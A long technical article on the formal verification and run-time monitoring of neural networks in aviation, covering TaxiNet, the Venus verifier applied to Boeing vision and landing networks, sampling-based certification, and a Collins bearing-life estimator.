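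Adding more examples of a failure could make the network perform worse. When Fremont and colleagues trained the generic network further with 20% more images, all from the intersection, the share of successful runs fell from 82% to 73%. Using the same number of extra images from the general program instead raised it to 85%.

Part of the improvement probably arises because the generic and Halton networks trained on scenes generated with the same program and simulator as the tests, whereas Boeing had assembled the original training set separately. The figures therefore measure how well retraining works when the developers know the mix of conditions in advance.

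All of this is falsification, an organised search for violations, which cannot prove that a system is safe. If a later version had passed all 4,000 random runs, the usual statistical rule of thumb would give 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 3 in 4,000 for this mix of simulated scenes. The tests would not include rare conditions that the Scenic program does not describe, such as snow on the markings. Fremont and colleagues judged a 14% failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

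### From error counts to a probability

Kadron and colleagues analysed the network alone in 2021, which does not show how often the aircraft would leave the taxiway. Several bad estimates in a row may take the aircraft over the edge, even though a single one may do no harm. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Corina Păsăreanu of NASA Ames and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, York and Boeing analysed the whole control loop. They replaced the camera and the network in the model with a table of error probabilities.

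The researchers considered an aircraft unsafe if it was more than 8 metres from the centreline, and so off the taxiway, or more than 35 degrees off course. They divided the safe range of positions into five bands and the safe range of headings into three. This turns TaxiNet into a classifier that picks one band for position and one for heading, which makes its errors easy to count.

In 7,035 of the 11,108 images, the aircraft was pointing roughly straight ahead. The network put 4,748 of these in the correct heading band, 2,139 in one outer band and 148 in the other, which gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. In another 2,101 images, the aircraft was pointing to one particular side, and the network wrongly put 91 of these (4.3%) in the straight-ahead band. At least in that direction, TaxiNet was much more likely to indicate a heading error that did not exist than to miss a real one.

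These probabilities replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present one. Each step starts with the aircraft's true position and heading, and the model draws estimates of both at random from the tables. The controller picks a steering command for those estimates, and a simple model of the aircraft's motion gives the new true position and heading. For example, if the aircraft is on the centreline and the draw produces a false heading error, the controller steers to correct it and moves the aircraft off the line.

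PRISM, a program called a probabilistic model checker, can then calculate the risk without running any simulations. Let Pₙ(s) be the probability of leaving the taxiway within n steps from state s, and let T(s, s′) be the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step. Then

Pₙ(s) = Σ T(s, s′) · Pₙ₋₁(s′)

where the sum covers every possible next state s′. The probability is 1 for any state off the taxiway, and P₀ is 0 for every other state. The calculation stays small however large the network is, because the chain contains only bands and probabilities. It is a proof about the chain, and it applies to the aircraft only as far as the tables and the motion model are accurate.

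The team also modelled a run-time guard, a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They built it with Prophecy, a tool that learns rules about the values of the network's neurons. A rule might be that if one neuron is zero and another is positive, the estimate is probably wrong. The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images, or 82.1%. After a rejection the system takes another image, and after a set number of consecutive rejections it aborts, for example by handing control to the pilot.

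The study plots its results against the number of steps. A hand calculation from its published model code gives a probability of leaving the taxiway within the first three steps of about 0.9% without the guard and 0.4% with it. The modelled aircraft probably needs at least three steps to get from the centreline to the edge, so the risk over a whole taxi would be higher.

### What the probabilities assume

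The probabilities come from a finite number of images, so the team used another tool, FACT, to calculate confidence intervals for the final risk. These intervals account for the limited number of images but not for unrepresentative ones, because the analysis assumes that the images are independent samples from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, and that these conditions do not change over time.

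The independence assumption matters because the chain draws a fresh error at every step. If a network is wrong on 10% of images and its errors occur at random, the probability of three errors in a row is 0.1%. If the network is instead always wrong during one tenth of the day and right the rest of the time, 10% of taxi runs will begin with three errors in a row. The Markov chain is the same in both cases because the error counts are the same.

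The causes that Fremont and colleagues found seem likely to produce errors in clusters, because low light lasts for an hour or more and an intersection fills the view for many images in a row. The calculated risks are therefore likely to be too low, possibly by a large factor, although Fremont and colleagues tested a different version of the network.

The guard has a similar weakness. If each image had an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, three rejections in a row would happen about 0.6% of the time. But a photograph taken a moment later in the same poor light will often be rejected for the same reason, so the system would abort more often than the model predicts. The extra aborts would be inconvenient but not dangerous.

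In a 2023 talk, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu called the method an average-case analysis and argued that a system should be safe at least in the average case. This is a sensible minimum, because a developer who finds an unacceptable risk at this stage has no reason to go on to harder conditions.

### Proofs about generated images

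Another way to deal with the camera is to train a second network to imitate it. Katz, Corso and colleagues did this at Stanford in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). (The lead author is Sydney Katz, not the Katz of Reluplex.) They worked with a much smaller network for the same task. It takes grey images of 8 × 16 pixels and steers a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan along a runway at 5 metres per second.

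The researchers first collected 10,000 images from X-Plane, each with a known position and heading. They used these to train a generative adversarial network, which consists of a generator that produces images and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish them from the X-Plane images. The generator's four inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two latent variables, which account for anything else that changes the image, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

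The generator's output has the same form as the controller network's input, so one can feed directly into the other. The combined network takes four numbers, which are as easy to bound as the inputs of ACAS Xu, and returns an estimated position and heading. The verifier needed a simple ReLU network, so Katz and colleagues trained one to reproduce the output of their original convolutional generator.

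The closed-loop proof starts by dividing all positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angle φ that the combined network could produce, over every position and heading in the cell and every allowed value of the latent variables. The position p and heading θ then change according to

p ← p + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

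where v is the speed, Δt the time step and L the distance between the front and back wheels. Putting the extreme values into these equations gives all the cells that the aircraft could reach next. Working backwards from the cells beyond the runway's edge, much as the Stony Brook analysis worked backwards from collisions, the method marks every cell from which the aircraft might leave the runway. From any cell that remains unmarked, the aircraft can never leave the runway.

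Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway wherever on it the aircraft starts, provided that the heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which probably have no room to turn. The researchers also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there indefinitely.

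The result is also stronger than the Markov chain's in one respect, because the verifier allows the worst latent values at every step. The proof therefore covers a long run of unfavourable images as well as a single one, as long as the generator can produce them.

The proof's weak point is that it covers only images the generator can produce. The generator has only four inputs, so its images form at most a four-dimensional surface in the 128-dimensional space of pixel values, and a real photograph will almost never lie exactly on that surface. The proof may not cover even the 10,000 images used for training. Katz and colleagues therefore measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from white to black, though most differences were spread over the whole image. The measure also helps in choosing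 between generators. One candidate produced only images from between the dashes of the centreline, so a proof based on it would have left out every view of a dash.

A small distance makes it plausible that the controller behaves similarly on the real image, but does not prove it. Katz and colleagues suggested verifying each generated image together with a margin of noise around it. If the margin were at least as large as the measured distances, the proof would extend to the training images.

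The proof would still not extend to conditions missing from the training data. The 10,000 images came from a single 200-metre stretch of runway, and the researchers left other times of day and other weather to future work. The proof therefore did not cover early-morning light and moving shadows, which had caused many of TaxiNet's failures. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 after finding that the generator often produced odd artefacts near the limits. This had little effect on the distances, but it means the researchers partly chose which images the proof covered.

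Later work has mostly improved the calculation. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) joins the aircraft's motion to the combined network and links several time steps. This keeps track of which steering angle belongs to which position, which the cell method loses by using only the extremes. The paper also lists the simplifications that made the 2021 proof possible, including reducing 200 × 360 colour images to 8 × 16 grey ones. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still describes generative models as the state of the art.

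### Monitoring the network in use

If nobody can prove in advance that the network will work correctly, engineers can monitor it during operation and take over when it goes wrong. Aviation engineers call this run-time assurance, and ASTM F3269-17 is a standard for it. The approach suits an aircraft on the ground because, unlike an aircraft in flight, it can simply stop.

In 2020, Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace and colleagues presented a run-time assurance system for learning-based taxiing. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration that applied the same principle to collision avoidance. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. Separate software predicts where both aircraft would go under each proposal, assesses the results and selects the route to follow. The test scenarios included a moving area of bad weather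 and a deliberately defective network. This arrangement requires the predictor, the selector and the backup planner to be trustworthy, but not the network.

A monitor also needs a rule for when to intervene. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derived one for TaxiNet automatically in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They modelled only the controller and the aircraft, and allowed the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. With perfect estimates, the modelled aircraft was always safe. A program then worked backwards from every unsafe state to find the estimates that could lead to it. Excluding those estimates leaves the weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition on the estimates that keeps the aircraft safe.

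In the model, an aircraft more than 2.7 metres right of the centreline and pointing more than 11.66 degrees to the right can stay safe only by turning left. The controller turns left if the network estimates this state correctly, but also if it estimates that the aircraft is near the centre and pointing right, or on the right and pointing straight ahead. Any other estimate leads to an unsafe state. This condition on the network's estimate is looser than requiring it to be correct, and Boeing used such conditions to help work out requirements for the network.

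To check a condition like this, a monitor needs the aircraft's true position, which is what the network is supposed to estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore produced a second version that uses only the sequence of estimates. With three bands for position and three for heading, this monitor has seven states, which match the seven combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach without an error. The monitor in effect uses dead reckoning. It starts from a known position, works out which command each estimate will trigger, and calculates where the aircraft must be.

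PRISM confirmed that the model with this monitor never becomes unsafe, whatever the camera records. The guarantee now depends on the motion model. A real aircraft drifts in a crosswind and its tyres slip, so small errors in the calculated position add up over a long taxiway. If dead reckoning were accurate enough throughout, the aircraft would hardly need the camera. A practical monitor would have to correct its position estimate from time to time with another sensor, which Păsăreanu and colleagues mention as a possible source of the true values.

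Even with 101 bands for position, the program took only 82 seconds on a MacBook Air and produced a monitor with 301 states. A bigger drawback than computing time is that the monitor stops the aircraft whenever an estimate breaks the condition. A monitor that keeps stopping the aircraft is safe but of little use, so Păsăreanu and colleagues took the measured error rates of a more accurate and a less accurate network and calculated how often each would cause a stop.

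## Boeing's obstacle, landing and pose networks under the Venus verifier, 2021 to 2023

In every proof about TaxiNet, researchers replaced the full-size network with a table of error rates, a much smaller network or an assumption about its output. In two studies, in 2021 and 2023, Boeing and Imperial College London instead applied the Venus verifier to three of Boeing's networks without modifying them. The Imperial group had developed Venus with support from Assured Autonomy, the DARPA programme for which Boeing built TaxiNet. The largest network analysed had about 100,000 neurons in the first study and about 1.6 million in the second.

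### How Venus divides the work

Venus first uses bound propagation to identify neurons that are always on or always off across the given set of inputs. Only the remaining neurons need an on/off variable in the MILP problem, so tighter bounds make the search smaller.

*Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) added to plain MILP encodings a way of using one neuron's state to settle another's. Suppose that neuron C receives a − b, where a and b are the outputs of neurons A and B in the layer before. The output of a ReLU is never negative, so if B is off, b is 0 and C receives a, which is at least 0, and passes it on unchanged. A search that has turned B off therefore never needs to try the case where C is off too. With n undecided neurons, this one rule removes a quarter of the 2ⁿ possible cases. Venus looks for such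 rules while the optimiser Gurobi is searching and adds them as constraints. Doing this during the search helps because more rules hold once some of the neurons are fixed.

The first version of Venus could also halve the range of one input and solve the two halves separately. This works well on ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. In an image, halving one pixel's range fixes the state of very few neurons, and halving every pixel's range produces too many pieces to solve. For images, Venus therefore relies mostly on the MILP solver.

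In *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2021) moved some of the branching out of Gurobi. Their program, Venus2, builds a graph of the dependencies between neurons. It picks the neuron whose state would fix the states of the most others, then creates one sub-problem with that neuron on and another with it off. It repeats this to a fixed depth and gives the remaining sub-problems to Gurobi, which can solve them in parallel. Building the graph takes time, so Venus2 first gives Gurobi the whole problem and begins its own branching only if the search grows past a threshold. In tests on a six-layer digit classifier with 1,536 neurons, Venus2 took about ten minutes per query at a radius of 0.05. Seven other tools, including the first Venus, exceeded the 30-minute limit on most of the same queries.

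The largest network in the 2020 experiments had 2,048 neurons, and Botoeva and colleagues wrote that no method could yet analyse the networks used in industry. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), Venus was entered in only three of that year's benchmarks, none of which used a convolutional image classifier.

### An obstacle classifier with 100,000 neurons

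Boeing's obstacle classifier sorts images taken from an approaching aircraft into ground vehicles, people and "novel" objects, meaning anything that is neither. Boeing trained it on vehicles and people only, and held back pictures of airplanes to test whether the network would classify them as novel. The network has two outputs, y₁ for "vehicle" and y₂ for "person", which always sum to 1. It reports a vehicle if y₁ reaches a threshold t₁, a person if y₂ reaches t₂, and a novel object if neither does. The design relies on unfamiliar objects producing middling values on both outputs.

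Boeing had to compromise on the thresholds, because high ones make the network report many ordinary vehicles and people as novel, while low ones make it classify novel objects as familiar. Before anyone tried to verify the network, Boeing settled on thresholds with a false alarm rate of 20% and an overall error rate of 30%. Kouvaros and colleagues drew their 20 test images at random from those that the network classified correctly, so even a perfect result would have covered only about 70% of the data.

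Kouvaros and colleagues tested local robustness at three radii. They ran Venus with the rewritten encoding for convolutional layers on a desktop with a ten-core processor and 128 GB of memory, and allowed two hours per query.

| Radius ε | Proved | Average time | Counterexample found | Average time | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 2,500 s | 0 | | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2,720 s | 2 | 4,850 s | 12 |
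| 0.01 | 0 | | 10 | 4,200 s | 10 |

The 60 queries add up to about 77 hours of solving time, of which the timeouts account for 44.

The solver never timed out at the smallest radius but often did at the other two. Botoeva and colleagues had seen a related pattern on handwritten digits, where the middle radii, between 0.05 and 0.07, were hardest. At a small radius, the bounds are tight and a proof is easy. At a large radius, the bounds are loose, but there are so many violations that the solver soon finds one. In between, the solver has neither advantage. The Boeing network may have a similar peak in difficulty, but with three radii and 20 images, the difference between 12 timeouts and 10 is no evidence of one.

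Kouvaros and colleagues wrote that because Venus is a complete verifier, a longer time limit would allow it to certify the remaining images. This overstates what completeness guarantees, which is only that Venus will eventually reach an answer. For an image that timed out, that answer may be a counterexample. Completeness also sets no useful limit on the running time, which could be three hours or too long to be practical.

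The study does not state the pixel scale, and the radii in the table cannot be interpreted without it. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, the three radii are about a fortieth of a grey level, a quarter of a level and two and a half levels. All 26 proofs would then cover only changes too small to produce another 8-bit image. Only the 0.01 radius would include other 8-bit images, and there Venus produced no proofs and found counterexamples for half the images. If the pixels run from 0 to 255 instead, even the largest radius is a hundredth of a grey level.

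The counterexamples have a similar weakness because Venus treats pixel values as real numbers. A counterexample may contain brightness values such as 131.4 and 87.9, and rounding these to whole levels might restore the original label. A developer could check by rounding each counterexample and running the network on it again, which takes a fraction of a second.

Local robustness treats every change of label as the same failure, although some are more serious than others. In the one counterexample that Kouvaros and colleagues describe in detail, changing each value by at most 0.01 caused the network to label a vehicle it had correctly recognised as a novel object. An aircraft that stops for anything in its way would presumably react the same to both. A change between "novel object" and "person" might matter more or less, depending on how the rest of the system uses the label.

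### When to reject a landing

The other network in the 2021 study is much more like ACAS Xu. At an airport without a control tower, nobody on the ground keeps aircraft and vehicles apart, so pilots follow published rules and watch out for one another. Boeing's network estimates the probability that a landing aircraft will collide with another vehicle. If the estimate exceeds 0.75 for any vehicle, the system rejects the landing and the aircraft climbs away to try again.

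The network's eight inputs are the aircraft's two position coordinates, heading and speed, and the same four values for the intruder. The inputs pass through two layers of 128 ReLU neurons to a single output. Boeing generated the training data with a simplified two-dimensional simulation of a square 10 kilometres wide. In the simulation, the aircraft flies like a Cessna 208 Grand Caravan, and the intruders move like simple cars and sometimes break the traffic rules. Each sample has the label 1 if the simulated run ended in a collision and 0 if not.

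The output neuron uses the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to turn any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Venus cannot encode this function, so Kouvaros and colleagues checked an equivalent condition on z. The sigmoid always increases with z, so the probability exceeds 0.75 exactly when z exceeds ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10.

They took 50 situations that led to a collision and 50 that did not, all of which the network had predicted correctly, and checked whether changing all eight inputs by up to ε could move the estimate across the threshold.

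| Radius ε | Safe situations: proved | Collisions: proved | Collisions: counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 2 |
| 1 | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 50 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 5 |

Venus resolved every query, taking less than 0.4 seconds on average. The method was the same for both networks. The landing network has 256 hidden neurons and eight inputs, which suits both the MILP solver and the splitting of input ranges.

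Each counterexample is a situation close to a known collision, yet the network would let the landing continue, so an error there would be dangerous. The aircraft would not necessarily hit anything, however. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest that a larger ε may reach situations in which the vehicles would miss each other, so that the network is right to change its answer. This would explain why the number of counterexamples rises from two to five as ε grows, but it is less convincing for the two found at 0.05, the smallest radius. Running the simulation from each counterexample would have shown which were real errors, but the study reports no such runs.

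Kouvaros and colleagues then changed one input at a time, reasoning that one faulty sensor is more likely than eight. At a radius of 1, changing the intruder's speed could flip the decision for 3 of 50 collision situations, while changing any of the other seven inputs could flip it for only one. They concluded that the network is comparatively sensitive to the intruder's speed and offered the plausible explanation that a slower intruder may arrive too late to be hit. The evidence is thin, since the difference is only two situations. The single failure for each of the other inputs may well be the same situation every time, one so close to the threshold that any change flips the decision.

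The inputs are also hard to compare fairly, because the study applies the same ε to all of them and gives no units. If positions are in metres and headings in radians, an ε of 1 moves the aircraft by up to a metre and turns it by up to 57 degrees. An engineer would normally choose a separate range for each sensor based on its known accuracy, and the verifier would accept those ranges just as easily.

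### A network that finds the corners of a runway

In their conclusion, Kouvaros and colleagues called for properties beyond pixel noise, such as robustness to changes in contrast. In 2023 Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, tried this on a much larger Boeing network. (By then Kouvaros and Lomuscio also worked for Safe Intelligence, a company in London.)

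The network is part of a prototype that works out an aircraft's pose during landing, meaning its position in three dimensions and its three angles of rotation. The prototype relies on 16 key points whose real positions are known: four on the outline of the runway, four on the threshold marking at its start and eight on the touchdown markings further along. The network finds these points in a camera image, and a standard geometric method called Perspective-n-Point then calculates the camera's pose from where they appear. The method is sensitive to wrong matches, so one misplaced point can make the calculated pose wrong.

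The camera takes images of 4,000 × 3,096 pixels, which the software converts to greyscale and shrinks to 112 × 112 pixels. For each key point, the network produces a heatmap of the same size as the shrunken image, and the software takes the pixel with the highest value as the point's location. The network is a U-Net, a design that condenses an image and then expands it. Skip connections carry the output of early layers directly to later ones, which preserves fine detail. This U-Net has 75 layers and about 2 million parameters. Earlier verification work on networks that label individual pixels had reached 22 layers and images of 64 × 84 pixels.

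Venus could not handle such a network because it required each layer to take its input only from the one before, whereas a U-Net layer may combine the outputs of several layers. Kouvaros and colleagues rewrote both the bound propagation and the MILP encoding to work on any arrangement of layers, which they describe as a complete overhaul. They also added operations such as transposed convolution, which enlarges an image. They write that Venus had until then supported only fully connected networks, so the version they started from presumably lacked the convolutional extension from 2021.

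The second problem was that Venus's bound propagation, which gave fairly tight bounds, was too slow for 1.6 million non-linear elements. The new version starts with interval arithmetic, which is loose but fast. Where these rough bounds show that a neuron is always on or always off, the slower, more precise methods do not need to relax it. This saves a lot of computation because many neurons are far from their switching point when the input changes only slightly. The precise bounds can sometimes prove the property on their own. If they cannot, Venus branches on undecided neurons and then passes what is left to Gurobi.

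### Brightness, contrast and noise

For the U-Net, the property is that all 16 key points stay on exactly the same pixels. Kouvaros and colleagues tested it against three kinds of disturbance:

white noise: every pixel changes independently by at most ε

brightness: x₀ + α, the same amount α added to every pixel of the image x₀

contrast: α · x₀, every pixel multiplied by the same factor α

Verifying brightness and contrast directly goes back to Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (2018). They placed the transformation in front of the network as an additional layer, with α as a variable between two limits. They argued that a noise region large enough to contain a noticeably brighter image also contains images that a person could no longer recognise, which no classifier should have to label correctly. A brightness property avoids this because it covers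 only the images along a line from slightly darker to slightly brighter. The verifier therefore has one free variable instead of 12,544.

Each query had a three-hour limit on a 12-core machine with a graphics card. This study does not specify a pixel scale either, so the grey levels in the table are based on an assumed scale from 0 to 1. They are also based on the assumption that the contrast ranges are deviations from a factor of 1.

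| Disturbance | Range | Largest change in grey levels | Proved | Counterexample found | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.00005 | 0.013 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.0005 | 0.13 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.05 | 12.75 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.0005 | 0.13 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.005 | 1.3 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.05 | 12.75 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| White noise | 10⁻¹³ | 0.00000000003 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
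| White noise | 10⁻⁸ | 0.000003 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The paper's contrast formula cannot be right for the ranges it gives. If the formula is taken literally, a range from −0.05 to 0.05 means multiplying every pixel by a number close to zero, and α = 0 turns every photograph into the same black image. A proof for all 20 photographs would then require them all to have their key points on the same pixels. The 2018 paper defines contrast in the ordinary way, with a factor below 1 reducing it and a factor above 1 increasing it, and mentions that turning every pixel black is usually irrelevant. Kouvaros and colleagues therefore probably meant (1 + α) · x₀.

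On that reading, the brightness and contrast results at ±0.05 are the most useful proofs in either study. Making the whole picture up to twelve grey levels brighter or darker moves none of the key points in 16 of the 20 images, and a 5% change in contrast moves none in 18. A real camera could produce such changes. Kouvaros and colleagues add that the network tolerates larger changes in contrast than in brightness. This may be partly because a contrast change affects dark pixels less. Multiplying by 1.05 alters a white pixel by twelve levels but a dark grey one by only two or three. Neither property covers a shadow across part of the runway, which was one of the problems with TaxiNet.

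A brightness change of about an eighth of a grey level moved a key point in two images. The property is strict, because it fails if any one of the 16 key points moves by a single pixel. This can happen when two neighbouring pixels in a heatmap have nearly the same value and a tiny change makes the second one higher. One pixel of the small image corresponds to a patch of about 36 × 28 pixels in the original photograph, so even a one-pixel move could affect the pose. Kouvaros and colleagues considered it likely that such errors would reach the pose estimate, because many counterexamples looked identical to the original images, but they did not report how far the estimated pose moved. A property that allowed each point to move by one pixel, or that limited the error in the final pose, would be closer to what landing an aircraft requires.

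The noise results are much weaker. Venus proved all 20 images robust at 10⁻⁸ and none at 0.001. According to the paper, the ranges were chosen to include the point where Venus starts finding counterexamples instead of proofs. For noise, that point could be anywhere between those two values, which differ by a factor of 100,000.

A radius of 10⁻⁸ has almost no practical meaning on any plausible pixel scale. When the photograph is shrunk, each small pixel may be an average of nearly a thousand original ones, so it can change by less than one grey level. But if one original pixel changes by a single level, the average still changes by about 0.000004 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is 400 times the radius. Computer arithmetic sets another limit. Networks usually run on 32-bit numbers, which are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart between 0.5 and 1, so no other 32-bit number lies within 10⁻⁸ of a pixel value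 in that range. The proof is valid for an idealised network that uses exact real numbers, but on an actual computer the rounding errors inside the network would be larger than the noise.

Rounding of this size also causes trouble in verification competitions. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 one competition began to check each counterexample in a single fixed software environment. A tool still receives full points if its counterexample's input meets the stated conditions exactly and the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001. But the organisers do not use such a counterexample to penalise another tool that claims to have proved the property.

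Noise with a radius of 0.001 allows a uniform brightness change of 0.0005, so the two images that failed the brightness test at 0.0005 were bound to have noise counterexamples too. At least the other six counterexamples needed a change that was larger or not uniform.

Kouvaros and colleagues also restricted the noise to neighbourhoods around the key points, to represent a scene in which only some parts are unclear. At a radius of 0.01, Venus proved every image robust with neighbourhoods of size 2 and none with neighbourhoods of size 64. If size 2 means a square of 2 × 2 pixels, the noise affects at most 64 of the image's 12,544 pixels, about half a percent. Squares of 64 × 64 pixels around all 16 key points could cover most of the image. A radius of 0.01 allows a pixel to change by up to two and a half grey levels, which an 8-bit camera can record but which is far too faint to represent a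 marking that is worn away or hidden by another aircraft.

### Is a large network out of reach?

Kouvaros and colleagues concluded in 2021 that formal verification can be applied to systems like Boeing's, and in 2023 that modern verifiers can handle U-Nets with up to two million parameters. By contrast, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that verification is NP-complete and therefore intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. Their paper, *Bounding the Black Box*, is a proposal from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem for certifying AI systems by statistical sampling.

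This claim is wrong about size, because Venus had produced 26 proofs and 12 counterexamples for a network of about 100,000 neurons five years before Levy and Perl wrote. The conclusion also does not follow from NP-completeness, which describes how the effort may grow in the worst case but does not set a number of neurons at which it becomes too great. Levy and Perl refer to the original Reluplex work, which dealt with networks of 300 neurons, and a few thousand was a fair description of what complete verifiers could manage in 2020. By 2026 the competition's benchmarks included an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. Its inclusion does not show that any tool settled the queries, but the results for CIFAR-100 classifiers with millions of parameters also suggest that verifiers can handle larger networks than Levy and Perl claimed.

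They also cite a comparison in which an exact method took hours on the ACAS Xu networks and more than 24 hours on slightly larger ones. That method was solving a harder problem, because it calculated what fraction of the inputs in a region violate the property, whereas a verifier only has to determine whether any do.

The number of weights in a network is a poor measure of how hard it is to verify. The layers described for Boeing's obstacle classifier contain only about 10,300 weights, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network. The classifier has so many neurons because a convolutional layer applies the same few weights at many positions in the image. The landing network has more weights, about 17,800, but only 256 hidden neurons. A typical proof took Venus a tenth of a second for the landing network and more than 40 minutes for the classifier.

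The number of undecided neurons, which grows with the radius, matters more than the network's size. At a radius of zero, the region contains one image, and a network of any size can be verified by running it once. A claim that a verifier can handle two million parameters, or that it cannot handle a few thousand neurons, therefore means little without a radius and a type of disturbance.

Levy and Perl's claim is better supported if it concerns independent noise on every pixel at a radius large enough to matter. Under that condition, Venus proved no images robust for either of Boeing's vision networks. It timed out on 22 of the 40 obstacle queries at the two larger radii and on 12 of the 20 U-Net queries at 0.001. Kouvaros and colleagues called scalability the biggest challenge, and both of their studies recommended adding run-time checks.

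Their case for applicability is strongest for properties in which only a few numbers vary. Venus settled all 120 brightness and contrast queries on the largest network, and every query on the landing network. The case is weaker for counterexamples, because finding one does not require a complete verifier. Botoeva and colleagues had noticed that a rival tool found counterexamples faster than Venus. Venus took over an hour on average to find each counterexample to the obstacle classifier, and a directed search of the kind many current tools run first might well have found some of them in seconds.

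Newer tools would probably do better on both vision networks. Venus ran on ordinary processors in the 2021 competition, while ten of the thirteen entrants in 2026 used machines with a graphics processor. Venus was not entered in 2026, but Elena Botoeva, first author on the original Venus paper, entered a new tool called Bright, which calculates its bounds on a graphics processor. It came seventh.

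Levy and Perl propose an alternative, RoMA, which applies random disturbances to an input and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each disturbed version. If these values follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA can estimate how often the confidence would cross a given threshold. It doesn't require access to the weights and works on networks of any size. On the ACAS Xu networks, its estimates were within 1% of the exact fractions and took less than 16 minutes. Boeing owns its networks and so has access to their weights, but an outside assessor might not.

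Random sampling would also almost never include the few noise patterns, out of an astronomical number, that are enough for a verifier to report a counterexample. Levy and Perl consider random sampling appropriate because aviation safety analysis treats component failures as random events, not as the work of an adversary. That position is reasonable for electronic noise in a camera, but harder to defend for a low sun or a worn marking, which disturb many pixels together and stay in view for many images.

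Sampling has its own problem of scale, which comes from the required failure rate instead of the size of the network. Levy and Perl propose to certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, using Hoeffding's inequality to work out the number of samples in advance. To keep the error of an average below t with a remaining risk of α, the inequality requires

n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2t²)

With α = 0.01 and t = 10⁻⁹, this gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. A computer that tested a million images per second would need roughly 73,000 years to test them all. A simpler calculation that allows no failures in the sample would reduce the number to about 4.6 billion, provided the samples are independent and represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

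## Collins Aerospace's bearing-life estimator and a learned avoidance manoeuvre, 2022 to 2023

Kouvaros and colleagues mostly checked whether small changes to an image could change the output of Boeing's vision networks. Engineers at Collins Aerospace based their requirements for a bearing-life estimator on what a mechanic would expect. A disturbed sensor reading should not change the estimated life much, and signs of further damage should not increase it. In a separate study, Darren Cofer of Collins and two co-authors checked whether a Boeing network that steers around other aircraft turns when a pilot would expect it to.

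### Predicting how long a bearing will last

A component's remaining useful life is the time it can keep working before it needs repair or replacement. An operator who can estimate it may service parts based on their condition instead of at fixed intervals. Collins expects savings such as fewer inspections and better-timed lubricant changes, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). Such estimates could also inform pilots in flight, but the version Collins studied with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) serves only maintenance on the ground.

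Overestimating a bearing's remaining life is worse than underestimating it, because a worn bearing then stays in the aircraft and may fail before the next inspection. If the estimate is too short, mechanics remove a good bearing, and the operator pays for a new one and for the time the aircraft is out of service.

The estimator takes as input a time window of sensor measurements from several successive moments, and may also take the flight phase, mission and environment. Some of the inputs are condition indicators, numbers that track the health of the part and, for a bearing, typically summarise vibration. Collins trained and tested the network on data recorded from bearings as they degraded.

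Collins has published three versions of the estimator, all convolutional networks with ReLU neurons that output a single number, the remaining life. They have between 5,500 and 28,000 neurons and take 400 to 800 input values, which would fit 20 values recorded at each of 20 or 40 moments. Convolution suits time series, as it does images, because the same few weights can detect a pattern, such as a sudden rise, wherever it occurs in the window. In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) released the trained networks with test data, example properties and the scripts that generate them, so outsiders can repeat the checks.

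### From a requirement to a query

Before a verifier can check a requirement such as "The estimate must be stable when a sensor reading is disturbed", an engineer has to decide which readings may be wrong, by how much, and how far the estimate may change as a result.

Let x₀ be one window from the test data and f(x₀) the life that the network predicts for it. Let S be the set of readings that may be wrong, δ the largest relative error and h the largest acceptable change in the estimate. The input region X then contains every window x with

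|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ δ|x₀ᵢ| for i in S, and xᵢ = x₀ᵢ for every other i

and the property is

|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ h for every x in X

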